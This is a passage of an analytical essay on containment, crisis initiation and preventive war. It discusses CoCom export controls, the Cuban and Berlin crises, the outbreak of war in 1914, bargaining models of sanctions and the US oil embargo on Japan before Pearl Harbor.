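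In the best-known violation, one breach led to another. Toshiba Machine of Japan at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment. Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg then supplied computer-controlled machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. US intelligence analysts discovered the propellers in 1987.

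The lists also tended to grow. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which shaped Defense Department policy, argued that controlling the knowledge needed to design and make products mattered more than controlling the products themselves. The report even favoured restricting ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Controls this broad target a rival's economy as well as its army.

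The worst dispute came after Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign firms. European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfill their contracts for a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union but caused a crisis within NATO.

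Estimates of CoCom's effect on Soviet technology vary. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the controls "probably" delayed Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, even allowing for different definitions of the field. Neither isolates the controls' effect, because the United States would have had some lead without them.

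Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, and the Soviets obtained much of what they wanted. But factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they adopted a new process. Soviet engineers also spent years copying Western factories that were out of date by the time the copies were finished.

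Lind and Mastanduno expect China to be a harder target than the Soviet bloc was. Chinese firms have absorbed foreign technology and improved on it, for example in solar panels and batteries. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10 per cent of the total trade of CoCom's members, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These countries also disagree about how threatening China is, and they have no committee like CoCom to bind them to a common control list. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to expand, leak and divide the allies, as CoCom's did.

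This is good evidence that controls weaken over time, but containment can succeed without stopping a rival's progress. According to the same source, the controls may have delayed the Soviets. Whether a delay of a few years is worth the sacrifice depends on what the country imposing the controls does with the time.

### Four tests of containment

Governments restrict exports for many reasons, and few say they want to keep another country weak. Copeland's definition and the American record suggest four tests for whether a policy is hard-line containment.

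1. *The sender fears decline.* Its officials expect the rival to gain on their country in power, and they adopt the policy at least partly for that reason. The best evidence is a forecast they wrote before the policy began, like the service chiefs' letter of 1944. A government may also restrict exports to a weak state that it merely considers dangerous.

2. *The policy targets the rival's growth, not a particular act.* Kim uses this distinction to separate containment from economic sanctions, which aim to change a state's behaviour in a dispute over a specific issue. Reagan's measures over Poland responded to a particular act, whereas the licensing system of 1948 was meant to hold back Soviet industry in general.

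3. *Good behaviour would not end it.* Sanctions normally come with the prospect of removal if the target changes its policy. Under containment, the rival could settle every current quarrel and the sender would still have its reason to continue. Published conditions do not settle the matter, since a government may choose ones it knows the rival will reject, as Washington did with its "recovery zone".

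4. *The sender accepts a higher risk of conflict.* Its leaders recognise that the pressure may provoke the rival and go ahead because they think decline is worse. In the other analysis that Lay circulated, the officials who ran the Marshall Plan weighed two policies. They warned that a near-total embargo would provoke retaliation and that there would then probably be "no turning back short of military war". They preferred selective controls, partly because the bloc needed Western imports too much to have an economic reason for strong retaliation.

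That preference shows that the fourth test is a matter of degree. A government can choose containment and still try to keep the risk of war low, so that risk should be compared with the one it would run under engagement. This test is also the hardest to apply, because leaders rarely write down how much risk of war they will accept.

The number of goods a policy bans is a poor guide to its purpose. *U.S. Policies and Programs in the Economic Field*, a 1951 draft policy of the National Security Council, proposed to keep banning all exports to communist China and North Korea, while requiring licences for trade with the Soviet bloc in Europe. The stricter rule applied to the countries American troops were then fighting in Korea, although the Soviet Union was the stronger long-term rival.

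A narrow ban on military goods could fail all four tests. Suppose a government stops selling missile parts to a neighbour that has started a border war. It may do so to protect its own troops or an ally's, without expecting the neighbour to overtake it. The neighbour's civilian factories can still buy whatever they need, so its economy grows as before. If the government sincerely promises to resume sales after a ceasefire, the neighbour can end the ban by changing its behaviour. The neighbour also has little reason to retaliate, because it never had a right to expect the parts.

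The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, also fails as containment, although its members list many sensitive technologies. It has no named target, Russia is a member, and each of the forty-two members decides for itself what to export.

A ban that covers only a few goods can still count as hard-line containment. If a government bans the export of a few types of machine tool, and the rival needs those tools to expand its whole engineering industry, the ban limits the rival's growth even though it affects little trade. The government may describe the tools as military goods, and this may be true, since the same machine can shape a submarine propeller or a civilian pump. Classifying the ban then requires knowing how it affects the rival's economy and whether officials intended that effect or merely tolerated it.

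## Starting a crisis, and how it can become a war nobody chose

Crisis initiation, the third of Copeland's options, is a response to sudden losses. A new missile base or a change of alliance can weaken a state's position within weeks, whereas an embargo takes years to slow a rival.

A crisis is a break in the normal dealings between states that makes war more likely. *Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016) counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45 per cent of which passed without any violence. It suggests that a crisis can even replace a war, because it lets governments settle a dispute with little bloodshed. The count mixes quarrels between small states with confrontations between great powers, so it is a poor guide to the danger of a nuclear crisis.

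### Why a government would create danger

The usual remedies for a power oscillation can be too slow. A new weapons programme takes years, and allies cannot cancel a missile base that a rival will finish next month. A government that starts a crisis is trying to get the rival to cancel the base itself, by making it more dangerous to keep than to give up.

A plain threat of all-out war between nuclear powers is hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can instead threaten to run a risk of war, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) discusses his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, but one can step closer to the edge,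 onto loose gravel, and the climber who is less willing to bear the shared risk will give way.

Suppose war would be fifty times as bad for the rival as giving up its base. The rival should then give up the base once the chance of war passes one in fifty, or 2 per cent. If the government that started the crisis would accept a risk of up to 6 per cent, the rival should retreat first. In practice, neither side knows the other's limit, and small risks add up. Ten steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk of war carry a combined risk of almost 10 per cent, which is more than either side would have accepted at the start. Leaders may still take all ten, because at each step they have survived the earlier risks and need to weigh only the new one.

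Whether starting a crisis works also depends on what the rival wants. In Jervis and colleagues' forum on 1914, Copeland distinguishes two kinds of state. A "chicken" player will take risks to win a concession but would rather settle than fight, like a driver who hopes the oncoming car will swerve. A "deadlock" player prefers war to any settlement on offer. A crisis can win concessions only from a chicken player, and if the rival is a deadlock player it merely affects when the war begins.

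Joshua Rovner, in the roundtable by Hymans and colleagues, doubts that such threats matter much and suggests that they may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. This is hard to rule out because a government that retreats in a crisis has usually received some inducement as well as a threat, as the Soviet Union had when it retreated from Cuba in 1962.

### Cuba, October 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had many more missiles that could reach its rival's territory, including some in Turkey. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, treats this imbalance as his main reason. He also wanted to protect Cuba's communist government from an American invasion, although according to the study this motive probably emerged only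 after the crisis had begun.

John F. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962. They would bring more American cities within range, and the launch sites would be ready long before the United States could answer with new weapons. Attacking the sites would also become more dangerous once the missiles could be launched in response. These facts fit Copeland's idea of a sudden loss that only the rival can undo. But the United States would still have had far more missiles, and Kennedy's advisers debated whether the deployment was a major escalation at all. Kennedy had been frustrated by a meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna the year before, and he felt that Khrushchev was testing him. He feared partly for his reputation, which a theory based on military power explains less well.

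Kennedy's advisers considered diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes of various sizes and a full invasion. They expected diplomacy alone to fail. The heads of the armed services thought a limited air strike would carry little risk of escalation, because they considered the Soviet leaders rational. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, worried about miscalculation and about officers using force without authority. The case for a limited strike weakened further when planners concluded that aircraft would have to hit other targets besides the missile sites. Any strike was also likely to kill Soviet personnel. A blockade would leave the next move to Khrushchev, and the United States could still attack later, but it could not remove the missiles already on the island.

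On 22 October Kennedy announced a "quarantine", a word his government chose because a blockade is an act of war in international law. Most American forces went on higher alert, though the air force in Europe did not. Khrushchev ordered his ships to keep going, but his colleague Anastas Mikoyan talked him out of it. On 24 October sixteen of the nineteen ships bound for Cuba changed course, and the other three stopped a few miles short of the quarantine line. Meanwhile Khrushchev sped up work on the launch sites. By 26 October Kennedy had concluded that the quarantine alone would not get the missiles out, and more of his advisers were pressing for an air strike.

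The most dangerous day was 27 October. A missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, which surprised the Soviet leaders. Four days earlier, Kennedy's advisers had decided that the United States should destroy the site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held back. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia. At sea, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine *B-59* to make it surface. By the best-known account, its captain thought war had begun and prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, talked him out of it. McNamara had forbidden lethal depth charges, but the crew still took the practice charges for an attack.

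The settlement combined a threat with concessions. In a letter that reached Washington on 26 October, Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A much harsher letter followed the next day. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, convinced Kennedy to answer the first letter. The president's brother Robert then told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles itself if Moscow did not agree to. He added that American missiles would leave Turkey, although Washington could not say so publicly. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

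Kennedy got what he wanted, but nobody can say whether the threat would have worked without the concessions. Accounts also differ on how close the two countries came to disaster. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter about Kennedy's adviser Paul Nitze, says they came very close, while Mazarr and colleagues point to considerable restraint on both sides. American intelligence reported throughout that the Soviet Union was neither mobilising for general war nor raising the alert level of its nuclear forces, and Khrushchev made no countermove in Berlin. The gravest dangers came from subordinates and accidents. The National Security Archive, in a passage reproduced in Dickinson College's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists unauthorised operations, misread signals and intelligence failures, and questions whether anyone can "manage" a severe crisis.

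### Who started the Cuban crisis

Kennedy started the Cuban missile crisis if starting a crisis means taking the step that creates an immediate danger of war, rather than the step that changes the balance of power. Khrushchev hoped to finish the missile bases before anyone noticed, and his government assured Washington that it was sending no offensive weapons. Kennedy could have kept the dispute private, or lived with the missiles as Khrushchev lived with those in Turkey. Instead he publicly demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chapter critical of Kennedy, calls his decision to go to the brink of nuclear war irresponsible. Many people would say that Khrushchev started the crisis, since there would have been no blockade without his missiles, and Mazarr and colleagues also trace it to his decision.

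This distinction is rather generous to Khrushchev. Washington had repeatedly warned him not to install offensive weapons in Cuba, and some of his own colleagues saw that the plan was provocative. Installing the weapons was likely to cause a crisis if the Americans discovered them, and he was wrong to think they would not. It seems fairest to say that Khrushchev created the threat to the American position and Kennedy chose to answer it with a crisis.

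In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev was trying to repair a weak position, and Kennedy was trying to prevent a loss. Both states were worried, so Copeland's theory fits whichever of them started the crisis. This is a problem for the theory, because it makes Cuba weak evidence that worried states start crises. Cuba is better evidence that when one state tries to fix its weakness, it can cause a sudden loss for another.

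### Berlin in 1948 and 1961

In 1948 the Soviet Union faced a loss in Germany. The United States, Britain and France were turning their occupation zones into a West German state, which would add much of Germany's industry to the Western side. After they introduced a new currency there in June, Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin to make them change course or leave the city. Vasquez and Owsiak (2025), in *The Berlin Crises*, find that atomic weapons had no obvious part in what followed. Stalin had none when he started the crisis, and Harry Truman never explicitly threatened to use his. Vasquez and Owsiak think the blockade did not lead to war largely because neither leader wanted another world war so soon. Western aircraft supplied the city, so Stalin could have made the blockade effective only by shooting them down, and he gave up in 1949. The crisis hastened what he had wanted to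 prevent by contributing to the founding of NATO and the division of Germany into two states.

The second Berlin crisis began in 1958 and peaked in 1961, when large numbers of East Germans, many of them young and skilled, were leaving through West Berlin. The East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, pleaded with Khrushchev to act. Khrushchev let him build a wall, which stopped the flight and ended the immediate crisis. Khrushchev then had no reason for a confrontation, even though the West had conceded nothing, which supports the view that he was trying to stop a loss. But the flow of refugees grew as the crisis went on, so it explains the events of 1961 better than it explains his first ultimatum in 1958. Vasquez and Owsiak write that each side could by then have retaliated after a nuclear attack. This did not stop Khrushchev from starting the crisis or Kennedy from considering nuclear war,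 though it made both men more careful.

### Three paths to an unintended war

Mazarr and colleagues call escalation inadvertent when a government chooses an action without realising that it will cross a line the opponent considers important. An accident, such as a collision between two aircraft, differs because nobody chose the action. Copeland uses "inadvertent" more broadly, to include wars that neither side wanted but both knowingly risked. Such a war can come about in three ways.

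One way a crisis can become a war is that leaders strike first because they fear an attack. The trigger is usually a military precaution, such as mobilisation or a higher state of alert, that looks like preparation for war. The fear grows quickly if whoever moves first gains a large advantage. Germany's war plan in 1914 required it to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. On 28 July the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that the military situation was becoming less favourable "from day to day".

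The smaller the advantage of striking first, the surer leaders must be that an attack is coming before they have reason to strike. Suppose they put their country's chance of survival at 0.95 if nobody attacks, 0.25 if they strike first and 0.05 if the rival does. Striking first then makes sense only if they are more than 78 per cent sure that the rival will attack. If striking first gave them only a 0.10 chance of survival, perhaps because the rival's missile submarines would escape, they would have to be more than 94 per cent sure. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make a crisis safer for both sides. Visible restraint also makes a crisis safer, as when France kept its troops ten kilometres back from the border in 1914. In 1962 the Soviet Union left its nuclear forces at their normal level of alert, although its leaders believed they were vulnerable to an American first strike.

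Sweijs and colleagues think threats of punishment do little to prevent unintended escalation. They recommend hotlines, clear rules of engagement and tight control over one's own forces. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

War can also start because leaders have staked too much on winning to back down. This path begins with a public demand or promise. Kennedy's broadcast of 22 October presented the crisis as a test of American "courage and commitment", which made it harder for him to accept the missiles later. Allies, voters and domestic rivals watch what a leader does next, and once people have died, leaders also feel an obligation to the dead. Sweijs and colleagues note that avoiding defeat can become a goal in itself, even if the original dispute was minor.

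A leader in this position needs a way to retreat without appearing defeated. Khrushchev could tell his allies that he had saved Cuba from invasion, and Kennedy could keep the bargain over Turkey secret. Ignoring a provocation can also help, as it did after the loss of the U-2. But a government cannot remove this danger altogether without weakening its threat. As Marc Trachtenberg argues in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, military preparations persuade a rival that a government is serious because they are risky.

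The slowest path to war is a spiral in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression. An arms programme or a new alliance can start it. People tend to see hostile intent in a rival's actions, assume that their own defensive motives are obvious, and plan for the worst. The United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and was still working covertly against the Cuban government. When American forces prepared for action in 1962, Soviet leaders saw another attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy and his advisers had seen the Berlin crisis of 1961 as a test of will rather than a Soviet effort to keep control of East Berlin.

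Restraint does not always break a spiral, because the other side may not notice it. Kennedy chose the blockade partly because it was moderate, but Khrushchev did not see it that way. Khrushchev's decision to turn his ships around did not convince Washington that he was ready to settle, either. Mazarr and colleagues find that American preferences became clear to Moscow only once, at Robert Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet ambassador. The best remedy is probably to communicate plainly in private and offer a concession the rival can check. This will fail if the rival really is aggressive, and it cannot solve the commitment problem.

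Containment can start a spiral without any crisis, since the rival may take it as preparation for an attack. But the spiral tends to move slowly in peacetime. Leaders have more time to think and talk, and can compromise more easily. Mazarr and colleagues warn that ordinary steps can still add up. A missile force that grows a little each year may eventually make a rival fear for its survival.

The other two paths depend more on a crisis. A government practising containment may stake its reputation on defending an ally or keeping up an embargo, but it rarely faces a deadline by which it must fight or retreat. A first strike out of fear almost always needs a crisis, because leaders must believe that an attack is days or hours away. Containment can make such a crisis more dangerous if it involves placing vulnerable forces close to the rival.

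Containment can also cause a crisis. The rebuilding of western Germany was part of the American effort to contain the Soviet Union, and Stalin started the Berlin crisis in 1948 to try to stop that loss. Any estimate of the risk of war under containment, like the one in the worked example above, should therefore include the crises the rival might start in response.

### How much rests on July 1914

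The belief that governments can lose control of a crisis owes much to the outbreak of the First World War. Van Evera (1984) argued that a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief in the advantages of attack, helped make the crisis of July 1914 uncontrollable. Writers on nuclear war drew on similar accounts. An essay in The New York Review of Books warned that American and Soviet warning systems might set off a series of mutually reinforcing alerts, which it said was "precisely what happened in Europe in 1914."

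Trachtenberg attacked this idea in a 1990–91 article, which Hymans and colleagues quote at length. He argued that the theory of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on this one episode, and that the evidence did not support the usual account of it. In his view, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had stopped trying to prevent the war, and military schedules had not overwhelmed the politicians. "There had been no 'loss of control,' only an abdication of control," Trachtenberg wrote. He also thought the theory was harmful because it lets politicians blame impersonal forces for their own decisions.

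Trachtenberg's later essay for Jervis and colleagues follows the decisions in more detail. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government began secret preparations for mobilisation, knowing that Germany might respond, and the Germans found out. On 29 July Bethmann learned that Russia was mobilising against Austria, and at three the next morning he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilisation. Trachtenberg largely accepts that this order cut short negotiations that would normally have led to an agreement. But the danger created by the earlier preparations had also made Bethmann willing to negotiate.

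Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated this interpretation with Trachtenberg in 1991, and historians still disagree about it. Copeland accepts that mobilisation schedules did not force anyone into war, but he objects that Trachtenberg ignores what each government wanted most. He sets out two possible rankings of Germany's preferences, from best outcome to worst:

- On Trachtenberg's view: local war in the Balkans > negotiated peace > existing peace > continental war with Austrian support > continental war alone.
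- On Copeland's view: continental war with Austrian support > local war > negotiated peace > existing peace > continental war alone.

If Germany had the first ranking, it took a gamble that went wrong; if it had the second, it got what it wanted. Copeland's best evidence comes from the last days of the crisis. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before its army expected to do much fighting in the east. Copeland sees no military reason for the haste and thinks Berlin wanted to prevent a last-minute deal between Russia and Austria. When it briefly seemed that day that France might stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

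Moltke's remark shows what the chief of staff wanted on 1 August, which may not be what the chancellor had wanted a month earlier. Bethmann's night-time demand to Vienna is also a problem for Copeland's argument, unless Bethmann made it only to shift the blame onto Russia, which is possible because every government wanted to look like the victim. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* says that mobilisation plans in the final days gave the need to justify a defensive war priority over the advantages of a sudden strike. This counts against the idea that fear of being attacked first drove the leaders into war, whichever ranking is right.

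Other historians and political scientists take positions in between. David Stevenson told the Carnegie Council that leaders in both camps knowingly risked war. Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate (2014), argues that the war was neither a preventive war deliberately launched by Germany nor purely an accident.

Much of this dispute depends on what "inadvertent" means. If it means that leaders lost the power to choose, Trachtenberg's criticism is convincing. But his own account of 1914 describes an inadvertent war in Copeland's broader sense, because governments that did not want a general war took risks that led to one. Pauly and McDermott make the related point that in a nuclear crisis, somebody still has to decide how to respond to an accident or a false alarm. The uncertainty comes largely from not knowing how frightened or angry people will decide.

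The idea also has some support from other cases. In late 1950 the American general Douglas MacArthur advanced towards the Yalu River, on the border between North Korea and China. Mazarr and colleagues call this one of the most consequential miscalculations about escalation in American history, because it brought China into the Korean War. That war was not a major war in Copeland's sense, however.

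Copeland argues that declining states started all the major wars he studies on purpose. If so, none of them is a clear case of inadvertent war, and scholars have to infer the danger from smaller wars and from near misses like those of 1962. His theory can still hold without such a case, because it requires only that leaders fear an inadvertent major war, as Kennedy and McNamara plainly did, and that they choose their policies accordingly.

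### Judging whether a step is escalatory

Mazarr and colleagues offer a more practical way to think about the risk. From earlier research, six historical cases, new technologies, and Chinese and Russian writings, they derive fifteen questions to ask about a proposed American action. The questions fall into five groups:

- *The setting.* Is the rivalry intense, is there already a crisis, and is the step out of proportion to what has gone before? Are reputations at stake, and are allies or other third parties making matters worse?
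- *The threat as the rival sees it.* Could the step be a prelude to a wider attack, or threaten its leaders, its command systems or its nuclear forces?
- *The rival's interests.* Does the step affect something the rival cares about a great deal, and would it kill the rival's people?
- *The chance of a settlement.* Does the step suggest that the United States is less willing to compromise, or leave the rival unable to reach its goals without escalating? Could it cause inadvertent escalation?
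- *The nuclear balance.* Would the step destabilise it?

The questions help explain why the blockade was the safer choice in 1962. The rivalry was intense and both governments had much to lose whichever option the United States chose. But an air strike would also have killed Soviet soldiers, destroyed nuclear weapons and looked like the start of an invasion. The blockade did none of this at first, and it left time for a settlement.

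Mazarr and colleagues say that the list does not predict what will happen and that no single number can measure the risk, though they give some questions more weight than others. Like Copeland, they chose most of their cases for the danger in them, so we cannot tell from them how often similar steps pass without trouble. A provocative step may even make war less likely if it deters the rival. The answers also depend on how the rival sees things, which outsiders may misjudge. Khrushchev, for example, badly misjudged how Washington would react to missiles in Cuba.

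A peacetime embargo looks mild by most of these standards. It kills no soldiers, threatens no command post, and may not change the nuclear balance. But a government that expects an embargo to block its economic development permanently may conclude that it can reach its goals only by escalating. A parallel RAND study for the US Air Force includes threats to China's economic development, as Chinese leaders perceive them, among six factors that determine how escalatory an American action is likely to be.

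## When economic pressure replaces war and when it provokes it

A government that slows its rival's growth may no longer have a reason to start a preventive war, but it may give the rival a reason to start one. A small bargaining model helps show when economic pressure can replace war.

### A condition for preventive war

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev uses a two-period version of the problem in his lecture notes. State A is declining and state B is rising. They divide something worth 1 now, such as the income from a disputed territory, and will divide the same amount again later. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later. The winner keeps everything from then on, and a war in either period costs A *c*A and B *c*B.

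If A fights now, it expects to gain 2*p*₁ − *c*A. If it waits, the most B can offer it today is the whole amount, 1. In the second period B will insist on at least what it could expect from fighting, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*B, so A can keep no more than *p*₂ + *c*B. A therefore prefers war now to any possible offer if 2*p*₁ − *c*A is greater than 1 + *p*₂ + *c*B. Rearranged, the condition is:

2*p*₁ − *p*₂ − (*c*A + *c*B) > 1

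Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The left side is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, so no offer prevents war. Fighting now is worth 1.5 to A, and peace is worth at most 1.4. B would give A the missing 0.1, because it expects to gain much more once it is stronger. But B has nothing more to give today, and A cannot rely on a promise to give it later, which is the commitment problem again.

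Now suppose containment holds *p*₂ at 0.5. The left side falls to 0.9 and peace can be worth as much as 1.6 to A, so a bargain exists. Any *p*₂ of 0.4 or more is enough, so containment needs to prevent only a fifth of A's expected decline.

With only two periods, the states have little future to fight over, which makes containment look easier than it may be. With ten periods, a single drop in A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75, after the first period, would be enough to make A fight. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) finds that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Containment that spreads the same decline over more years may therefore postpone a war without preventing it.

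Experiments offer some support for the basic logic. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side made offers and the declining side accepted them or fought. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising side could commit to a later offer. Letting them communicate or play each other repeatedly also reduced the number of wars. The players were individuals competing for small sums in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to governments.

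### Sanctions that smooth a shift in power

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, argue that governments can use sanctions for military containment, to smooth a shift in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. Their model assumes that sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them, according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the research.

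A declining sender may be weaker after sanctions than before, even if they slowed its decline. In the example above, its chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under containment, but would have fallen to 0.3 without it. Anyone who only compared before with after would call containment a failure, so McCormack and Pascoe want to judge sanctions against what would have happened without them. This is right in principle, but it makes containment hard to evaluate, because its defenders can always reply that the decline would otherwise have been worse.

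According to Peace Science Digest, moderate sanctions greatly reduce the probability of war in the model, while sanctions that are too weak or too destructive can increase it. Weak sanctions barely reduce the shift in power, which explains why they fail to prevent a war but not why they would make one more likely. They might do so when the choice between war and peace is already close, since a sanction that causes its sender some economic loss and changes little makes peace slightly less attractive. Very severe sanctions may push the target to arm quickly, or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

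Severe sanctions can provoke war by making peace more wasteful than fighting. In the two-period example, suppose that containment holds *p*₂ at 0.5, that the sender loses 0.05 and the target 0.10 from it as long as peace lasts, and that the target can still fight at today's odds. Peace then wastes 0.15 in total and war would waste 0.20, so the states can find a division that both prefer to fighting. If the target instead loses 0.30, peace wastes 0.35, and no division is better than war for both states, however much the sanctions shift the later balance of power.

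In this example, sanctions replace war if they prevent enough of the decline and do less damage than the war would. These requirements conflict when the target is resilient, because the sender may have to do a lot of damage to shift even a little power.

McCormack and Pascoe illustrate their argument with two cases in which the sender wanted to destroy an adversary's military capability. One is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran had greatly expanded its defence budget and armed forces before the sanctions, but it depended on Western weapons and spare parts. Peace Science Digest reports that by the end of the war, only 12 of Iran's 500 helicopters still worked, and the country had received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war.

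Iran shows that sanctions can weaken an army that relies on imported parts, but it is weaker evidence that they prevented a war. Iraq was also destroying Iranian equipment, and a country in the middle of one long war is unlikely to start another against a superpower. To conclude that sanctions prevented a war, we would need evidence beyond the condition of Iran's helicopters that the United States would otherwise have attacked Iran out of fear of its growth.

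### When the target begins to decline

Economic pressure that protects one state's position worsens the target's. A target that had expected to rise may now expect to decline, and its leaders then face the same choices as any declining state's leaders.

Copeland built a theory around this possibility in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*. Liberals had long argued that trading states keep the peace because war would interrupt their trade, while realists such as Kenneth Waltz thought that dependence on others made states feel vulnerable. Copeland argues that the effect depends on trade expectations, a state's beliefs about its future access to the goods and markets it depends on. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) summarises this as the claim that trade supports peace only if states do not fear that their partners will cut them off.

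Expectations about future trade might matter more than its present volume. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to a country, and losing it would cost 15 because the country's factories could not run without imported fuel. If its leaders see a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, they expect to gain 7.5. If they see only a 30 per cent chance, they expect to lose 7.5. A country can thus have a strong economic reason for peace one year and a strong reason to seize its own supplies a few years later, even if its trade has not changed.

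Japan before the Second World War is an important case for this theory. It had few resources and relied on foreign markets for raw materials, including energy. It had to export to pay for them, which became harder as other countries raised their tariffs, including the United States with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of June 1930. Japan had been adding to its resources by conquest since the 1890s, and in 1932 it gained control of Manchuria, a resource-rich region of north-eastern China.

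When Japan went to war with the rest of China in 1937, Franklin Roosevelt's government responded with "moral embargoes", requests that American companies not sell certain goods to Japan. It went further in July 1939, giving six months' notice that the United States would leave its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. The National Interest's *The Forgotten Reason Japan Attacked Pearl Harbor* describes how Roosevelt then used a new export control law to stop sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal, and later of all metals.

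Each of these steps gave Japan's leaders more reason to doubt that they could keep buying what they needed. In August 1940 the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, described a Japanese sphere of influence that would include the Dutch East Indies, Malaya, Indochina, Burma, Australia and India. Such a bloc would have freed Japan from American suppliers and confirmed American fears about what a stronger Japan would do.

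Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 removed the main threat to Japan on the Asian mainland. Matsuoka wanted to attack the Soviet Union at once. On 2 July the government decided to advance into South-East Asia instead, "no matter what obstacles may be encountered", and accepted that this might mean war with Britain and the United States. Later that month Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina. Washington froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, and the British and Dutch soon joined the embargo. Japan lost three-quarters of its overseas trade and almost nine-tenths of its oil imports.

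On 31 July the new foreign minister, Toyoda Teijiro, cabled Japan's ambassador in Washington that economic relations were "so horribly strained that we cannot endure it much longer". He added that Japan had to secure the raw materials of the South Seas to survive. Export Law Blog's *Economic Sanctions and War* quotes the cable, which American codebreakers intercepted. After months of negotiation, Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

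The cable is good evidence that the loss of trade made Japan's leaders more willing to fight. But they had chosen the southern advance more than three weeks before the oil embargo, so the embargo cannot explain that decision. The earlier restrictions may help explain it, though the United States had imposed them in response to Japan's conquests in China. Fear of losing supplies encouraged Japan to expand, and its expansion then led to the loss of more supplies. Historians who start the story in 1930 rather than 1937 will tend to give more weight to the closing of markets and less to Japanese ambition.

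### Whether the United States wanted to provoke an attack

Scholars disagree about what Roosevelt meant the embargo to do. Some think he wanted to deter Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while the Germans were advancing on it. A Soviet collapse could have left Germany and Japan in control of most of Eurasia. Others think he hoped to provoke Japan so that the United States could enter the war against Germany.

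Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude in *Pearl Harbor* that Roosevelt wanted war and knew about the total oil embargo on Japan, which the State Department official Dean Acheson put into effect. They also use the case to show that coercion can lead to war by working too well. Lehmann (2009) agrees that the embargo was deliberate but sees it as part of a much longer policy. In his account, the United States had shaped Japan's dependence on American oil since soon after the First World War, partly through its dealings with Britain and the Netherlands.

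Pearl Harbor shows how a target can respond when an embargo threatens its economy. If Roosevelt wanted a war, the attack is not an example of containment escalating unintentionally, but a government that hopes to avoid war can still learn from Japan's reaction.

### Why a probable loser might fight

The two-period condition cannot explain Japan's attack. If a state's chance of winning is below one half, 2*p*₁ is less than 1, and subtracting *p*₂ and the costs of war lowers it further. The condition therefore never holds for a probable loser, however steep its decline. In 1940 Japan's economy was 23 per cent the size of America's, so it is hard to see how its leaders could have thought a long war favoured them.

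Monteiro and Debs make a related complaint about Copeland's theory. They argue that war is also costly, so it is unclear why a state that expects slower growth would choose to fight, especially if the weakness that makes it dependent also makes it likely to lose. They also repeat Jack Snyder's criticism that the theory does not trace trade expectations to objective features of the international system. This is a serious problem in practice, because if the main evidence that leaders were pessimistic about trade is that they went to war, their pessimism cannot explain the war. Documents written beforehand, such as Toyoda's cable, reduce the problem, but outsiders will seldom have them during a confrontation.

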